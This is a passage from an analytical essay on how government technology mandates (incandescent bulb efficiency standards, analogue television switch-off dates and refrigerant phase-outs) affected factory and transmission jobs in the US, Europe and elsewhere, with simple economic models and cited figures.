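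General Electric studied converting an incandescent plant. A company spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the refit would take at least $40 million and that the resulting bulbs would still sell for at least 50 percent more than competitors' (Vestel (2010), in *The Battle of the Bulbs*). Yan said that American production would add 10 percent or more to the cost, or 45 to 50 cents a bulb. A compact fluorescent cost about $2 in a multipack, according to NRDC, an environmental group that supported the standards. Fifty cents is a quarter of that price, so the two estimates are closer than Yan's 10 percent suggests. Both sources had an interest in their estimates, since General Electric was defending a closure and Yan was seeking $12.5 million in public money for an American factory.

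Some American plants did gain work. General Electric spent $60 million on its factory in Bucyrus, Ohio, and added 135 jobs there, equal to two-thirds of those lost at Winchester. But Bucyrus is in another state, and its factory made the long fluorescent tubes common in offices. Osram Sylvania, the American arm of the German lamp maker Osram, converted its incandescent factory in St. Marys, Pennsylvania, to halogen bulbs and kept 265 jobs. NRDC also cited plans for more than 800 jobs at new factories for LEDs (light-emitting diodes) near Durham, North Carolina, and concluded that job creation was "overwhelmingly positive". That may have been fair for the country as a whole, although much of the evidence was announced plans. The new jobs did not help Toby Savolainen, a 49-year-old Winchester worker who told a reporter, "When you're 50 years old, no one wants you."

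### Did the law close the plants?

Joe Barton, a Texas congressman who introduced a bill to repeal the standards, blamed the law for the 200 layoffs at Winchester. *The Clean Energy Future Looks Dim for Light Bulb Workers* (Kreutzer, 2010), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the same argument. A General Electric spokeswoman had given the argument some support when the company announced the closure, saying that with governments around the world setting efficiency standards, ordinary bulbs would be "legislated out of existence".

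Defenders of the law replied that the closures had begun before Congress passed it. In October 2007 James Campbell, the head of the division, attributed the cuts to "consumer buying patterns". The *Los Angeles Times* article "Lights out for 1,400 GE workers" reports his estimate that traditional bulb sales were shrinking by at least 10 percent a year. The company had cut about 3,000 lighting jobs worldwide in the previous year. According to a company spokeswoman, the incandescent market halved in the five years to 2009, a fall of about 13 percent a year. At that rate it would have halved again by 2014, when the last of the household limits took effect.

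The October 2007 date is weaker evidence than it seems, because manufacturers already expected a rule. The Congressional Record (2007) for September contains a Senate bill on lamp standards. Legislators in California and Nevada had drafted their own, and General Electric cited new efficiency standards in its announcement as one reason demand was falling faster. A petition over a Philips glass plant in Danville, Kentucky, suggests an even earlier date. The Department of Labor's *Notice of Revised Determination on Reconsideration* (2008) lists the documents the union submitted, including a company briefing and a trade magazine article titled "Is It Time to Ban the Bulb?", both from March 2007. Policy also caused some of the fall in demand, since compact fluorescent sales jumped in 2006 and 2007 while federal and state campaigns promoted them.

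The better evidence for an earlier decline comes from before March 2007. In December 2006 the Department of Labor (2006) certified workers at General Electric's Austintown plant for trade assistance, ten months before the company announced the plant's closure. In 2004 investigators found employment, sales and production falling at the company's plant in Ravenna, Ohio, which made discharge lamps rather than household bulbs (Department of Labor). If plants outside the rule were also shrinking, the rule cannot explain the whole decline.

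Trade certifications are biased evidence of what caused job losses, however, because investigators ask whether foreign competition "contributed importantly" to the layoffs and have no reason to ask whether a regulation did too. The Danville workers made glass for bulbs and Christmas ornaments, and they qualified only because an ornament maker had stopped buying.

The Winchester finding deserves more weight because General Electric said it would keep making common bulbs abroad. The efficiency limits applied equally to imported bulbs, so they cannot explain why the company preferred to make the same product in another country. They may explain why it saw no point in paying to keep an old American production line competitive. Most likely, cheap imports and shrinking sales had already put the plant in danger, and the law brought its closure forward.

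The evidence does not yet show how much earlier the Winchester plant closed because of the law. A good measure of the loss is job-years, the number of jobs multiplied by the number of years by which the rule shortened them. If the plant would have closed in 2010 anyway, the law eliminated no job-years there. If it would have lasted until 2014, the law eliminated about 800 job-years, and if it would have lasted until 2020, about 2,000.

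General Electric's internal records could narrow that range. A closure study dated before 2007 would be strong evidence against blaming the law, as would figures showing that orders for exempt bulbs fell as fast as orders for barred ones. A forecast that the plant would make money until the limits took effect would support Barton. The recession was under way when the company announced the 2009 closures. To remove its effect, an analyst could compare Winchester with General Electric plants that sold other lamps to the same American customers.

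### The second stage, withdrawn and restored

The government's treatment of the 45-lumen rule provides another, rougher test. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022) gives the history. From 2011 to 2017, Congress barred the department from spending money to implement or enforce the household wattage limits. In January 2017, the department widened its definitions to cover more kinds of bulb, starting in 2020. The trade association sued. In September 2019, under President Trump, the department withdrew the wider definitions, and in December it declined to tighten the standard and ruled that the 45-lumen requirement did not apply.

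The trade association predicted that this would not slow the market, because LEDs already made up about 70 percent of general-purpose bulbs. That may be true, but the law may still have been necessary. The American Ceramic Society points out that manufacturers had spent a decade preparing for 2020. Adoption in 2019 therefore already reflected the rule, even though it did not take effect on schedule.

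The retreat also failed to save the remaining factories. Workers at St. Marys had already qualified for federal help in 2012 because of rising imports. In April 2019, two months after the department proposed withdrawing the wider definitions, the factory's owner, Ledvance, announced that it would close the plant, eliminating about 175 jobs. The company had invested $10 million in making LED bulbs there, but world LED prices had fallen by about 60 percent over six years, and LED bulbs lasted a decade or more. KUOW's *Lighting Industry's Future Dims As Efficient LED Bulbs Take Over* reports that Ledvance supported the government's reversal but also complained of uncertain policy. Switching to halogen had therefore preserved the plant's 265 jobs for less than a decade.

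The Department of Energy reinstated the requirement of 45 lumens per watt in 2022, and retailers have not been allowed to sell bulbs below it since August 2023. A 2024 rule, announced in the department's *DOE Finalizes Efficiency Standards for Lightbulbs to Save Americans Billions*, will require most general-purpose bulbs to produce more than 120 lumens per watt starting in July 2028.

In 2026 the second Trump administration proposed new procedures for setting efficiency standards, under the headline *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*. The proposals repeal no existing lamp standard, as Inside Lighting's *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards* (2026) notes, but they would make future ones harder to justify. A firm that has already scrapped its old production lines gains little from a repeal. Manufacturers welcomed a more predictable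 process but asked the Department of Energy not to apply it to completed standards (Walton (2026), in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*).

### German lamp plants and the European dates

The European Union agreed in 2008 to phase out incandescent bulbs in steps. Manufacturers could no longer ship 100-watt bulbs from 1 September 2009, and the last step took effect in September 2012. If the rule were the main cause of job losses, the losses should cluster around those years. In Germany, Osram and Ledvance, its former general lamp business, announced these cuts.

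| Announced | Company | Planned cuts in Germany | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Osram | 220 | 14 months before the first step |
| September 2008 | Osram | Up to 620 | 11 months before the first step |
| 2014 | Osram | 1,700 | About two years after the last step |
| November 2017 | Ledvance | Up to 1,300 | Five years after the last step |

The September 2008 figure comes from Eurofound, an EU agency that records large restructurings, and probably includes the 220 from July. The later figures come from the same agency's entries for Osram (2014) and Ledvance. On these numbers, planned cuts after the last legal date were nearly five times as large as those before the first. The table leaves out Osram's plan to cut 4,700 jobs worldwide, announced in 2012, the year of the last step. The plan included several German sites, but without a German total it can't be compared.

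The reasons given for the cuts also suggest that the bulb rule was not the main cause. Osram's management attributed the July 2008 cuts mainly to the dollar exchange rate and growing competition, according to *OSRAM streicht 220 Stellen* (2008), a leaflet from the metalworkers' union IG Metall and the company's works councils. When Osram welcomed the EU phase-out in January 2009, more than 95 percent of its sales already came from other kinds of lamp (LEDs Magazine's *EU ban on incandescent lamps will help consumers and the climate* (2009)). The large cuts came later, when LEDs displaced those lamps as well. Osram did less of the manufacturing of LED products itself, and its chief executive said in 2012 that new jobs would only partly make up for losses in the traditional business (Osram).

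Jobs at Osram's Augsburg site seem to have declined gradually before its closure was announced. The site had 1,780 employees in September 2008, when Osram planned to cut up to 435 jobs within about two years and said it wanted to avoid direct dismissals. It lost 235 jobs from 2012 and another 105 in 2014, with severance pay for the last group. In 2017, Ledvance, the lamp business that Osram had split off, announced that the site would close. Ledvance had about 650 employees there at the time. The 2008 and 2017 headcounts may not cover the same departments because of the split.

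The link to the ban was more direct in France. In June 2009, less than three months before the 100-watt ban, Osram was converting its 800-person plant at Molsheim to other products because of the coming EU rule. It asked 600 production workers to accept a cut of about an eighth in pay and hours for three years, and planned to lay off 108 who refused (Evertiq's *Osram* (2009)).

### Why factories close before the deadline

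A legal deadline limits how long a manufacturer has to recover money it spends on the old product. Suppose a production line needs a $6 million overhaul and would then earn $2 million a year, so the owner needs three years of sales to recover the cost. If sales must stop on 1 January 2014, an overhaul due after the start of 2011 is not worth paying for, and the line shuts instead. The lead time, meaning how long before the deadline overhauls stop being worthwhile, is roughly the cost of the next necessary investment divided by the yearly earnings it would protect. Falling sales lengthen it because the line earns less each year.

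Foreign suppliers can meet the remaining demand for an old product after domestic factories close. When the Winchester factory closed, compact fluorescents made up about a quarter of American lamp sales, and three out of four sockets still held an incandescent bulb. Five years after those factory jobs were lost, only 18 percent of households reported having no incandescent bulbs at home.

The formula for peak displacement, Nκ/4, assumes that jobs disappear in step with adoption. For factory work, the losses should be counted from when the rule became credible rather than when it took effect, and modeled as whole plants closing. With N = 437 and a market speed κ of 0.30, the formula gives a peak of about 33 jobs a year, whereas General Electric announced the end of all 437 at once. The law does not explain all of that difference, because whole plants also close without a mandate. Most employees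 at the three plants could take a company retirement package, which would have reduced the number looking for work.

The choice of dates matters just as much when measuring the losses afterwards. Comparing employment at Winchester in December 2011 and January 2012 would show no effect from the standard, because the factory had already been empty for more than a year.

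## Planning for a single switch-off date: analogue television

A household could change its light bulbs one at a time because the new bulbs fitted the old sockets. Television viewers had less freedom because an analogue set needs a converter to show a digital broadcast, and a station that ends its analogue signal cuts off every viewer who still depends on it. Governments therefore set dates for ending analogue signals, and those dates determined when stations needed extra engineers and when transmission companies lost income.

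### Why stations and viewers wait for each other

Television signals occupy spectrum, the limited range of radio frequencies that governments divide among broadcasters, phone companies and other users. Digital broadcasting fits several programmes into the space of one analogue channel and uses about a fifth of the transmitter power per channel, according to *Transition from analogue to digital terrestrial television broadcasting* (2026), a guide from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The spectrum becomes free for other uses only when the analogue signals stop.

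Until the switch-off date, broadcasters usually send the same programmes in both analogue and digital form, which is called simulcasting. A country can give the digital signal a new band of frequencies, but Britain fitted it into bands that analogue television already used. This approach relies on viewers tolerating slightly more interference for a while.

Running both signals is expensive because each station has to power and maintain two transmitters. The director of engineering at WEWS, a Cleveland station, expected to save $10,000 a month by ending the analogue signal, and an executive at the station group Belo put the power saving from one large transmitter at $40,000 a month (TV Tech's *It's Over! Sort of …*). Even so, few stations would gain by going first. Let S be the monthly saving, R the monthly revenue a station earns from viewers who use an aerial, and a the share of those viewers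 who can receive digital. If the rest stop watching, shutting down alone pays only when

S > R(1 − a), or a > 1 − S/R.

Suppose a station would save $10,000 a month by ending its analogue broadcast and earns $500,000 a month from aerial viewers. It should wait until 98 percent of those viewers have switched to digital. If all the stations in an area stop on the same day, each risks less because unprepared viewers can't turn to a rival's analogue channel.

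The ITU guide says that broadcasters can persuade viewers to buy digital receivers only by offering a wider range of good programmes or by threatening to end the analogue service. Manufacturers have little reason to add digital tuners until buyers ask for them.

### Digital tuners, largest sets first

The United States dealt with manufacturers separately. In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, concluded that too few sets with digital tuners were reaching shops and ordered manufacturers to include the tuners in stages. Starting with the largest screens made sense because a tuner adds proportionally less to the price of a large set.

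The FCC later brought some of the dates forward. A 2005 FCC notice gives the original timetable for mid-sized and smaller sets, and TV Tech's *FCC Speeds Up DTV Tuner Deadline* gives the dates for the largest. The final dates are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006) and the Federal Register (2005).

| Screen size | Half of new sets | All new sets | Earlier date for all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
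| 36 inches and over | July 2004 | July 2005 | unchanged |
| 25 to 35 inches | July 2005 | March 2006 | July 2006 |
| 13 to 24 inches | no halfway step | March 2007 | July 2007 |
| Under 13 inches | no halfway step | March 2007 | no requirement |

Video recorders also had to comply by March 2007, and only sets with very small screens were exempt. Trade groups for manufacturers and retailers asked the commission to drop the interim step for mid-sized sets, which required half of production to comply, and offered to meet the full requirement four months early. They probably objected because shops would struggle to sell the required digital sets beside cheaper analogue ones.

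The tuner rule worked like a ban on selling new analogue-only sets that let households keep the ones they had, but the switch-off would eventually make those sets useless without a converter. Manufacturers could ship small analogue-only sets until the end of February 2007, less than two years before the date then planned for the switch-off. Applying the rule earlier to small sets, which many households keep in bedrooms and kitchens, would have left fewer people needing help in 2009.

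### One national date, moved twice

The American government first planned to end analogue broadcasting by the end of 2006, and later chose 17 February 2009. It offered each household up to two $40 coupons towards converter boxes, but TV Tech's *DTV Deed is Done* reports that the money ran out on 1 January 2009. In its account of the delay, NTIA, the federal agency running the coupon scheme, cites a January estimate by the audience research company Nielsen that 6.5 million households were unprepared. Congress moved the deadline to 12 June. The change became law on 11 February, six days before the old date (FCC (2009)).

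Stations could still switch early, and 641 had done so by 17 February, most of them in smaller markets (FCC, *Initial Phase of DTV Transition Encouraging*, 2009). Others followed in groups through the spring, including 78 on 16 April (McAdams, *More Than 900 Stations Wait for June*, 2009). On 12 June, 971 full-power stations ended regular analogue programming, and about 790 had stopped before then (Congressional Research Service, *The Transition to Digital Television*). About 55 percent of stations switched on the final day, so the national deadline was less abrupt than its reputation suggests.

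The delay gave viewers time to prepare. By June the number of unready households had fallen to 2.8 million, or 2.5 percent of the total. That percentage understates the remaining problem, because homes with cable or satellite service could ignore the change. TV Tech's *DTV Transition Generally Rated Successful* estimates that the final shutdown affected about 15 million households. If all the unready homes were among them, nearly a fifth of the affected households were unprepared in the last week, compared with 43 percent in January.

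Those two shares can be used to calculate the speed of adoption, κ. The log-odds of being ready rose from 0.27 to 1.47 in about five months, so κ was roughly 3 a year, more than ten times the median of 0.26 for digital technologies in Greene and colleagues' records. The deadline was not the only cause, because Congress also added money for coupons and broadcasters advertised the change heavily. The calculation also depends on a rough count of affected homes. Still, market adoption is seldom nearly that fast.

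Nielsen found that unprepared households were more likely to be young, poor, from ethnic minorities and without internet access. After 12 June, 118 stations in 85 markets kept providing a signal that unprepared viewers could receive (TV Tech).

Stations that had prepared for February paid for the delay. An anonymous engineer at a large station, writing in Broadcasting & Cable's *Airtime*, complained that stations had to renegotiate contracts with tower crews, probably at higher prices, and run two transmitters for another 115 days. At $30,000 a month, the highest electricity bill the engineer quoted for one transmitter, powering the second one for that long would have cost about $115,000. The engineer had an obvious grievance, but the bill falls within the range other stations reported.

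### Region by region in Britain

Britain ended analogue television one region at a time between 2008 and 2012. Arqiva, which runs the country's television transmitters, had to build a digital network to replace both the analogue network and an earlier low-power digital one. Its contract with the BBC covered 1,154 transmitters and was worth more than £1.8 billion, including inflation, with Arqiva operating the network until 2031 (AIB).

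The regional timetable let planners order equipment in sequence. During the programme, a study for the regulator, Ofcom, found that Arqiva was already ordering equipment for regions up to and including London. It found that only Tyne Tees and Ulster, due in late 2012, left an opportunity to change frequencies during the switchover. A regional schedule therefore gives later regions some flexibility, but much less than their switch-off dates suggest.

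The timetable also let workers carry their experience from one region to the next. In 2007, the engineering company Babcock won a contract to install low-power transmitter cabins in 15 regions at relay sites, which rebroadcast a main transmitter's signal to places it can't reach, mostly rural ones. At the first site, Bonchester Bridge in the Scottish Borders, the crew had ten hours to get the station back on air for the six o'clock news, according to The Channel (2012), a broadcasting trade magazine. Other sites needed tree cutting or a temporary electricity supply.

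The schedule also had to absorb outside delays. Arqiva lists poor summers, the Icelandic ash cloud and the Japanese earthquake among the events that threatened the work or the supply of equipment. Any of these could have held up the whole country if there had been a single national date. With regional dates, a delay would mainly have affected the regions next in line, though a long one could still have pushed back every region after them.

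Industry spent more than £1 billion on the switchover, which made Freeview, the free digital service, available to 98.5 percent of homes (Digital UK). This figure measures coverage, so it is not comparable to the American figures for prepared households. Britain also had one transmission company and could schedule its work centrally, whereas American stations had many owners, each with its own towers and contracts.

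### A short surge in demand for crews

A switch-off creates work before it removes any. Stations need people to install transmitters, climb towers to replace antennas and remove the old equipment. If the job needs W years of work and has to be finished in T years, the average workforce is

W/T.

Arqiva put the British switchover at 1,200 person-years of work over five years (Digital TV News' *Arqiva to build digital infrastructure in Gibraltar* (2012)), an average of 240 people. Finishing in one year would have taken 1,200 people, all of whom would have needed other work afterwards. The peak was higher than 240 because the work was not spread evenly. Arqiva's figure may also leave out people who made the equipment or helped viewers at home.

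The supply of qualified crews limits how small T can be. The United States met this limit again when it had to move nearly 1,000 television stations to new channels after a spectrum auction that ended in 2017. Few crews could do the work on tall towers, so the FCC scheduled the moves in ten phases between 2018 and 2020. Congress also created a fund to repay stations and cable companies for eligible costs. The FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the “Next Generation” Broadcast Television Standard* (2025) cites this fund among its precedents for public support.

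Switching off in phases is appealing because it reduces the number of tower crews needed at once. If 1,000 stations each need a crew for three weeks, a single date six months away requires about 115 crews, while spreading the work over two years requires about 29. If only 40 crews existed, stations could not all meet the single date however large the penalty, and they would bid up the price of hiring those crews.

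Helping viewers creates a much shorter peak in work. A national call centre received 317,450 calls on 12 June 2009, and stations put their own engineers on the telephones. WEWS took about 420 calls that Friday and 30 on the Saturday. Two days of work does not require permanent hires, and stations had little trouble covering it with existing staff.

### What happened to the transmission jobs

France offers the clearest case of jobs tied to an analogue network. In 2009 TDF, the country's main transmission company, announced a plan that could cut at least 550 of its 2,400 jobs between September 2009 and December 2010. France planned to complete its switch-off by the end of 2011, so most of the cuts would come before then. Eurofound's *TDF, Internal restructuring in France* (2009) reports that about 40 percent of the company's income came from analogue transmission. Of its €800 million in French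 sales, €300 million came from analogue and only €100 million from digital. The company said that new digital channels, radio and mobile television would not make up for the lost analogue income.

The planned cut of 550 jobs, 23 percent of the workforce, was smaller than the 40 percent of income at risk. A digital network still needs towers, sites and engineers, so much of the work would survive the switch, and counting 40 percent of the workforce as exposed would have overstated the loss. Management said the cuts were also meant to make the company more competitive in new markets, so it is unknown how many of the 550 were due to the switch-off.

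TDF expected to make most of the cuts through attrition and early retirement. Ordinary departures alone would probably not have been enough. At the average American rate of 10.6 percent a year, about 330 of the 2,400 employees would have left in 16 months, leaving about 220 cuts to be made through early retirement or dismissal. The gap could have been larger, since French turnover differs from American turnover and people with specialised skills may stay longer. Unions called a two-day strike against the plan. The company's figures describe its plan, and the actual cuts may have differed.

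Arqiva had a new long-term contract to replace its analogue work, while TDF said it had no such contract. Arqiva's largest reported job cuts came years after the switchover, when it prepared to cut about 500 staff, roughly a third of its workforce. The company attributed the cuts to the sale of its telecoms business, while press reports also mentioned streaming and falling broadcaster income (IBC365's *Arqiva confirms ”need to reduce the size of our workforce”*). Neither explanation involves the end of analogue. Reports of this kind would not show any smaller job cuts among Arqiva's contractors as the building work finished in 2012.

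American stations seem to have lost few engineering jobs, because the same people looked after both transmitters. Station managers told TV Tech that their next task was to scrap or sell the old equipment, and a senior executive at Media General, another station group, planned to continue maintenance "using the staff we have". These few managers were speaking days after a change they had run themselves, during a recession that was cutting broadcasting jobs anyway. Their comments are fair evidence about transmitter jobs but poor evidence about jobs elsewhere in the station.

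The cost of complying with a mandate can also threaten jobs that the technology does not replace. In the Philippines, regulators cleared the way for digital television in December 2014 and planned to begin switching off analogue in 2019, starting with the capital. The broadcaster GMA then laid off about 100 reporters, camera operators and drivers in regional offices, citing falling revenue, duplicated work and the need for capital to pay for the digital shift (Dela Paz, in *Downsizing workforce inevitable as PH TV surfs the digital wave*). GMA had set aside 2 to 3 billion pesos (about $45 to $67 million) for infrastructure. An analyst who counted only transmission staff would miss these losses, but they cannot all be attributed to the mandate because GMA also cited falling revenue.

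The American rule gave manufacturers no direct reason to close picture-tube factories. It required a digital tuner, which they could put in a tube set as easily as in a flat one, and a converter box kept old tube sets working. Viewers were buying flat screens in the same years for other reasons, though the switch-off may have hurried some of them into replacing a set. Measuring that effect would require comparing tube sales in countries with early and late switch-off dates. Without that comparison, including tube-plant closures in the job losses attributed to the switch-off would repeat the error of blaming the bulb standards for every lamp factory that closed.

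### A decline without a date

India's pay-television companies have shrunk without a deadline, as viewers moved to streaming services, internet-connected sets and YouTube. Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, compared their staff numbers over about a decade. The companies differ in size, so the average yearly fall is the best way to compare them with TDF.

| Company | Period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Average fall per year |
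|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDF (planned) | September 2009 to December 2010 | 2,400 | 1,850 | 18 percent |
| DishTV | 2015 to 2025 | 1,020 | 344 | 10 percent |
| Sun TV | 2016 to 2025 | 1,906 | 932 | 8 percent |

DishTV lost two-thirds of its permanent staff, a far larger share than TDF planned to cut. But the decline averaged 10 percent a year, slow enough that a company with average American turnover could have made the whole reduction by not replacing people who left. TDF's plan was too fast for that. The Indian figures leave out contract workers, and the yearly averages may hide some sharp cuts.

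Some workers still lost their jobs where the decline was slow. Employment at India's local cable operators, which are much smaller businesses, has fallen by 31 percent since 2018, and operators who answered industry surveys reported laying off nearly 38,000 workers. Recruiters also describe fewer openings for programme schedulers, transmission managers and installation technicians, while more than 65 percent of current hiring demand in satellite television and broadcasting is for data, digital product and technology roles. A technician who loses a job in such a market has more time to look for another, but the occupation is shrinking everywhere. Viewers who leave pay television also reduce total demand for its services, whereas French viewers kept watching the same channels through a different signal.

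### Marchant's three mandates

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, compares American mandates for digital television, electric vehicles and non-incandescent light bulbs in *Complexity and Anticipatory Socio-Behavioral Assessment of Government Attempts to Induce Clean Technologies*. All three had worthy aims but ran into controversy, delays and confusion, and achieved at best partial success. Marchant concludes that governments should use technology mandates only as a last resort, try harder to anticipate their social and economic effects, and build in continuing review and adjustment.

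The switch to digital television fits the description of delay and confusion, since its date changed twice and its coupon fund ran out of money. But "partial success" seems harsh, because almost every American household had prepared by the final day. Three contested cases also can't establish how mandates usually perform. The advice to use mandates as a last resort is weaker for broadcasting than for light bulbs, because an individual station or viewer gains so little by switching first.

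Continuing review is hard to apply to a switch-off date. The 2009 delay, an adjustment of the kind Marchant recommends, cut the number of unready homes by more than half. It also penalised the stations that had relied on the original date, and if a government moves a deadline often enough, people learn to wait. Publishing the conditions for a delay in advance would reduce this problem. But if those conditions depend on how many viewers have bought receivers, viewers and manufacturers can postpone the date by doing nothing.

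### No date for the next American standard

The United States now faces the same choice with a newer digital standard, ATSC 3.0, also known as Next Gen TV. In 2017 the FCC let stations adopt it voluntarily. Most existing sets can't receive it, so stations that adopt it must generally keep providing their main channel in the current standard, ATSC 1.0. A station can't send both on one channel, so neighbouring stations share channels, with one carrying the new signals for several broadcasters and others carrying the old ones.

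Full-power stations had launched the service in more than 80 markets by October 2025, but only seven of those markets had been added since January 2024. Manufacturers had sold about 14 million compatible sets by the end of 2024, so at most 11 percent of the country's 125 million television households could have had one. At the median speed for digital technologies, adoption would reach 90 percent in about 2041. The manufacturers' trade association forecasts that more than half of the sets sold each year will include the new tuner by 2028, which suggests faster adoption, since people replace their televisions regardless of the tuner.

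In February 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) asked the FCC for a mandate in two steps. Full-power stations in the 55 largest markets, with about 70 percent of viewers, would complete the change in February 2028, and the remaining full-power stations would follow in February 2030. The NAB also wanted a new tuner requirement, which manufacturers opposed as premature. A small survey by the manufacturers' trade association found that sets with the new tuner cost $80 more on average.

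The commission responded in October 2025 with a proposal to let stations stop simulcasting when they choose, but it only asked for comments on a final date. NAB (2026) replied that the market needs a fixed date as a "focal point". Edward Czarnecki, a vice president at an emergency-alert equipment company, reached a similar conclusion using game theory. He argued that an indefinite transition is the policy least able to solve the coordination problem, provided that broadcasting still serves the public and the new standard can preserve that role (Winslow (2026), in *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies*). He sits on the board of the body that develops the standard, but he made the filing in a personal capacity.

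Opponents dispute that proviso. Low-power stations want to choose between ATSC 3.0 and the rival 5G broadcast technology, and their association strongly opposes any mandate that covers them. Butts (2026), in *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown*, considers it highly unlikely that the broadcasters' proposed dates will hold. In 2009 nobody doubted that digital would replace analogue, but setting a date now would commit viewers and stations to a standard that may not be the best use of the spectrum.

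On 2 December 2026 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was not "all in" on any option, including ATSC 3.0, 5G broadcast, a spectrum auction or doing nothing (Tayloe and Daneman (2026), in *Carr*). He expects the commission to consider broadcasters' spectrum in 2027. At the same event an executive at Gray, a large station owner, said it is hard to get manufacturers to commit to compatible equipment without a firm end date.

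## Replacing a technology in steps over decades: refrigerants

Governments have phased out chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners by limiting how much companies may make or import each year and lowering the limit in steps. Owners may keep using and repairing the machines they have. The end of analogue television in the United States was more abrupt, because an old set without a converter lost its programmes the day stations ended their analogue signals.

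A refrigerant is the fluid that carries heat out of a refrigerator or a room. From the 1930s the usual refrigerants were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were also used in foams and aerosol cans and as solvents. CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 the United States and 23 other countries signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Manufacturers moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but do warm the climate. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 added HFCs to the treaty, which already limited CFCs and HCFCs.

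### How a falling cap works

The cap starts from a baseline, the amount that a country made or used in a reference period. After a cut of x percent,

cap = baseline × (1 − x/100).

The treaty measures a country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each chemical by how much it damages the ozone layer, with the most common CFCs counting as 1. According to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018), China's baseline production of about 434,000 tonnes of HCFCs a year counted as only about 29,000 weighted tonnes, or 0.07 weighted tonnes per actual tonne.

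A government then divides the cap among producers and importers as allowances, usually in proportion to their past sales. In the United States, companies may trade them. Suppose two producers make 100 tonnes each and the cap falls by 40 percent. Giving up a kilogram of sales costs the first producer $2 and the second $8. If each cuts 40 tonnes, the total cost is $400,000. If the first producer cuts 80 tonnes and sells its spare allowances to the second, the total cost is $160,000.

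Trading makes the cut cheaper, but it can also concentrate job losses. The second plant now runs at full output, while the first produces a fifth of what it used to and will probably close.

The cap covers only newly made gas, so owners of old machines can refill them with gas that technicians have recovered from other machines. This matters because refills can use far more gas than the first filling. A supermarket system that holds 1,000 kilograms and leaks a fifth of it each year needs 200 kilograms a year in refills. Over 20 years, that adds up to 4,000 kilograms, four times the first filling.

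Supply of the old chemical and demand for it have to fall together. According to the World Bank document, if demand falls faster, the chemical becomes cheap and its users have no reason to switch. If supply falls faster, illegal production becomes profitable.

### Three chemicals, two sets of dates

The treaty gives developing countries later dates and, for some chemicals, a later baseline that lets their industries grow first. Percentages in the table are cuts from the baseline, and a freeze holds output or use at the baseline level.

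| Chemical | Countries | Baseline period | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Developed | 1986 | Freeze 1989, 75% in 1994, 100% in 1996 |
| CFCs | Developing | 1995 to 1997 | Freeze 1999, 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007, 100% in 2010 |
| HCFCs | Developed | 1989 | Freeze 1996, 35% in 2004, 75% in 2010, 90% in 2015, 99.5% in 2020, 100% in 2030 |
| HCFCs | Developing | 2009 to 2010 | Freeze 2013, 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025, 97.5% in 2030, 100% in 2040 |
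| HFCs | Developed | 2011 to 2013 | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| HFCs | Most developing | 2020 to 2022 | Freeze 2024, 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
| HFCs | India, Gulf states and a few others | 2024 to 2026 | Freeze 2028, 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

The small amounts of HCFC that remain legal near the end of the phase-out are mostly for repairing existing equipment. The HFC baselines include a share of each country's HCFC baseline because countries were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs.

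American law has followed the treaty and sometimes moved ahead of it. The original treaty called for only a 50 percent cut in CFCs. *The High Cost of Cool*, a 1990s study by Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that in 1990 Congress set 2000 as the end date for CFCs, and that the government moved it to the end of 1995 after NASA scientists warned in early 1992 of severe ozone loss over North America. The United States ended the supply of newly made HCFC-22, the main gas in home air conditioners, for new equipment in 2010 and for repairs in 2020. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 applies the HFC cuts for developed countries, starting in 2022.

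The whole sequence takes six decades, but the first replacement was quick. Developed countries went from a freeze on CFCs to a ban in seven years. In Greene and colleagues' records, technologies that replaced an existing one typically took 34 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption. The measures differ because a freeze does not correspond to 10 percent adoption, but the gap is wide. Producers learned in 1992 that they had less than four years left, so a long and stable timetable can't be the only reason the phase-out is known for going smoothly.

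### Forecasts of ruin

Before and after 1987, American industry groups emphasized that businesses making or using CFCs provided several hundred thousand jobs. That figure reflects how widely CFCs were used but gives little indication of how many jobs a ban would end. Under the method used for lamp factories, an appliance plant counts as exposed only if it can't build the same refrigerator with a different gas, and most could.

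The comparison between forecasts and outcomes is better documented for costs. Pew (2013) reproduces a table from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, that shows forecasts that replacing CFCs in car air conditioners would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car. The later figure was $40 to $400. In 1989, phasing out halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, was considered impossible, but by 1993 it was considered technically and economically feasible.

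Pew was campaigning for regulation and chose examples that suited its case, so the table does not establish how often such forecasts are wrong. As the phase-out in developed countries was finishing, a DuPont author still called the economic costs high in *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*. But adding $400 to the price of a car was too little to reduce car sales much, so the later figures also count against forecasts of large job losses among car makers.

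The forecasts went wrong partly because they assumed the available substitutes would not change. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) traces the search that followed the first scientific warnings. The cap helped fund some of that search by guaranteeing customers for any substitute that worked.

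### What closed in China

China has the fullest record of closures because it made about 90 percent of the world's HCFCs and its production plan relied on foreign funding that came with reporting rules.

CFCs were the first refrigerants to be phased out. According to World Bank project records, China produced 50,351 weighted tonnes in 1997 and none after 1 July 2007, apart from a small exemption for essential uses. This was two and a half years before the treaty's deadline. A 2007 announcement republished by Pick-upau, a Brazilian environmental group, says that 31 factories making CFCs or halons had already shut and five more were closing.

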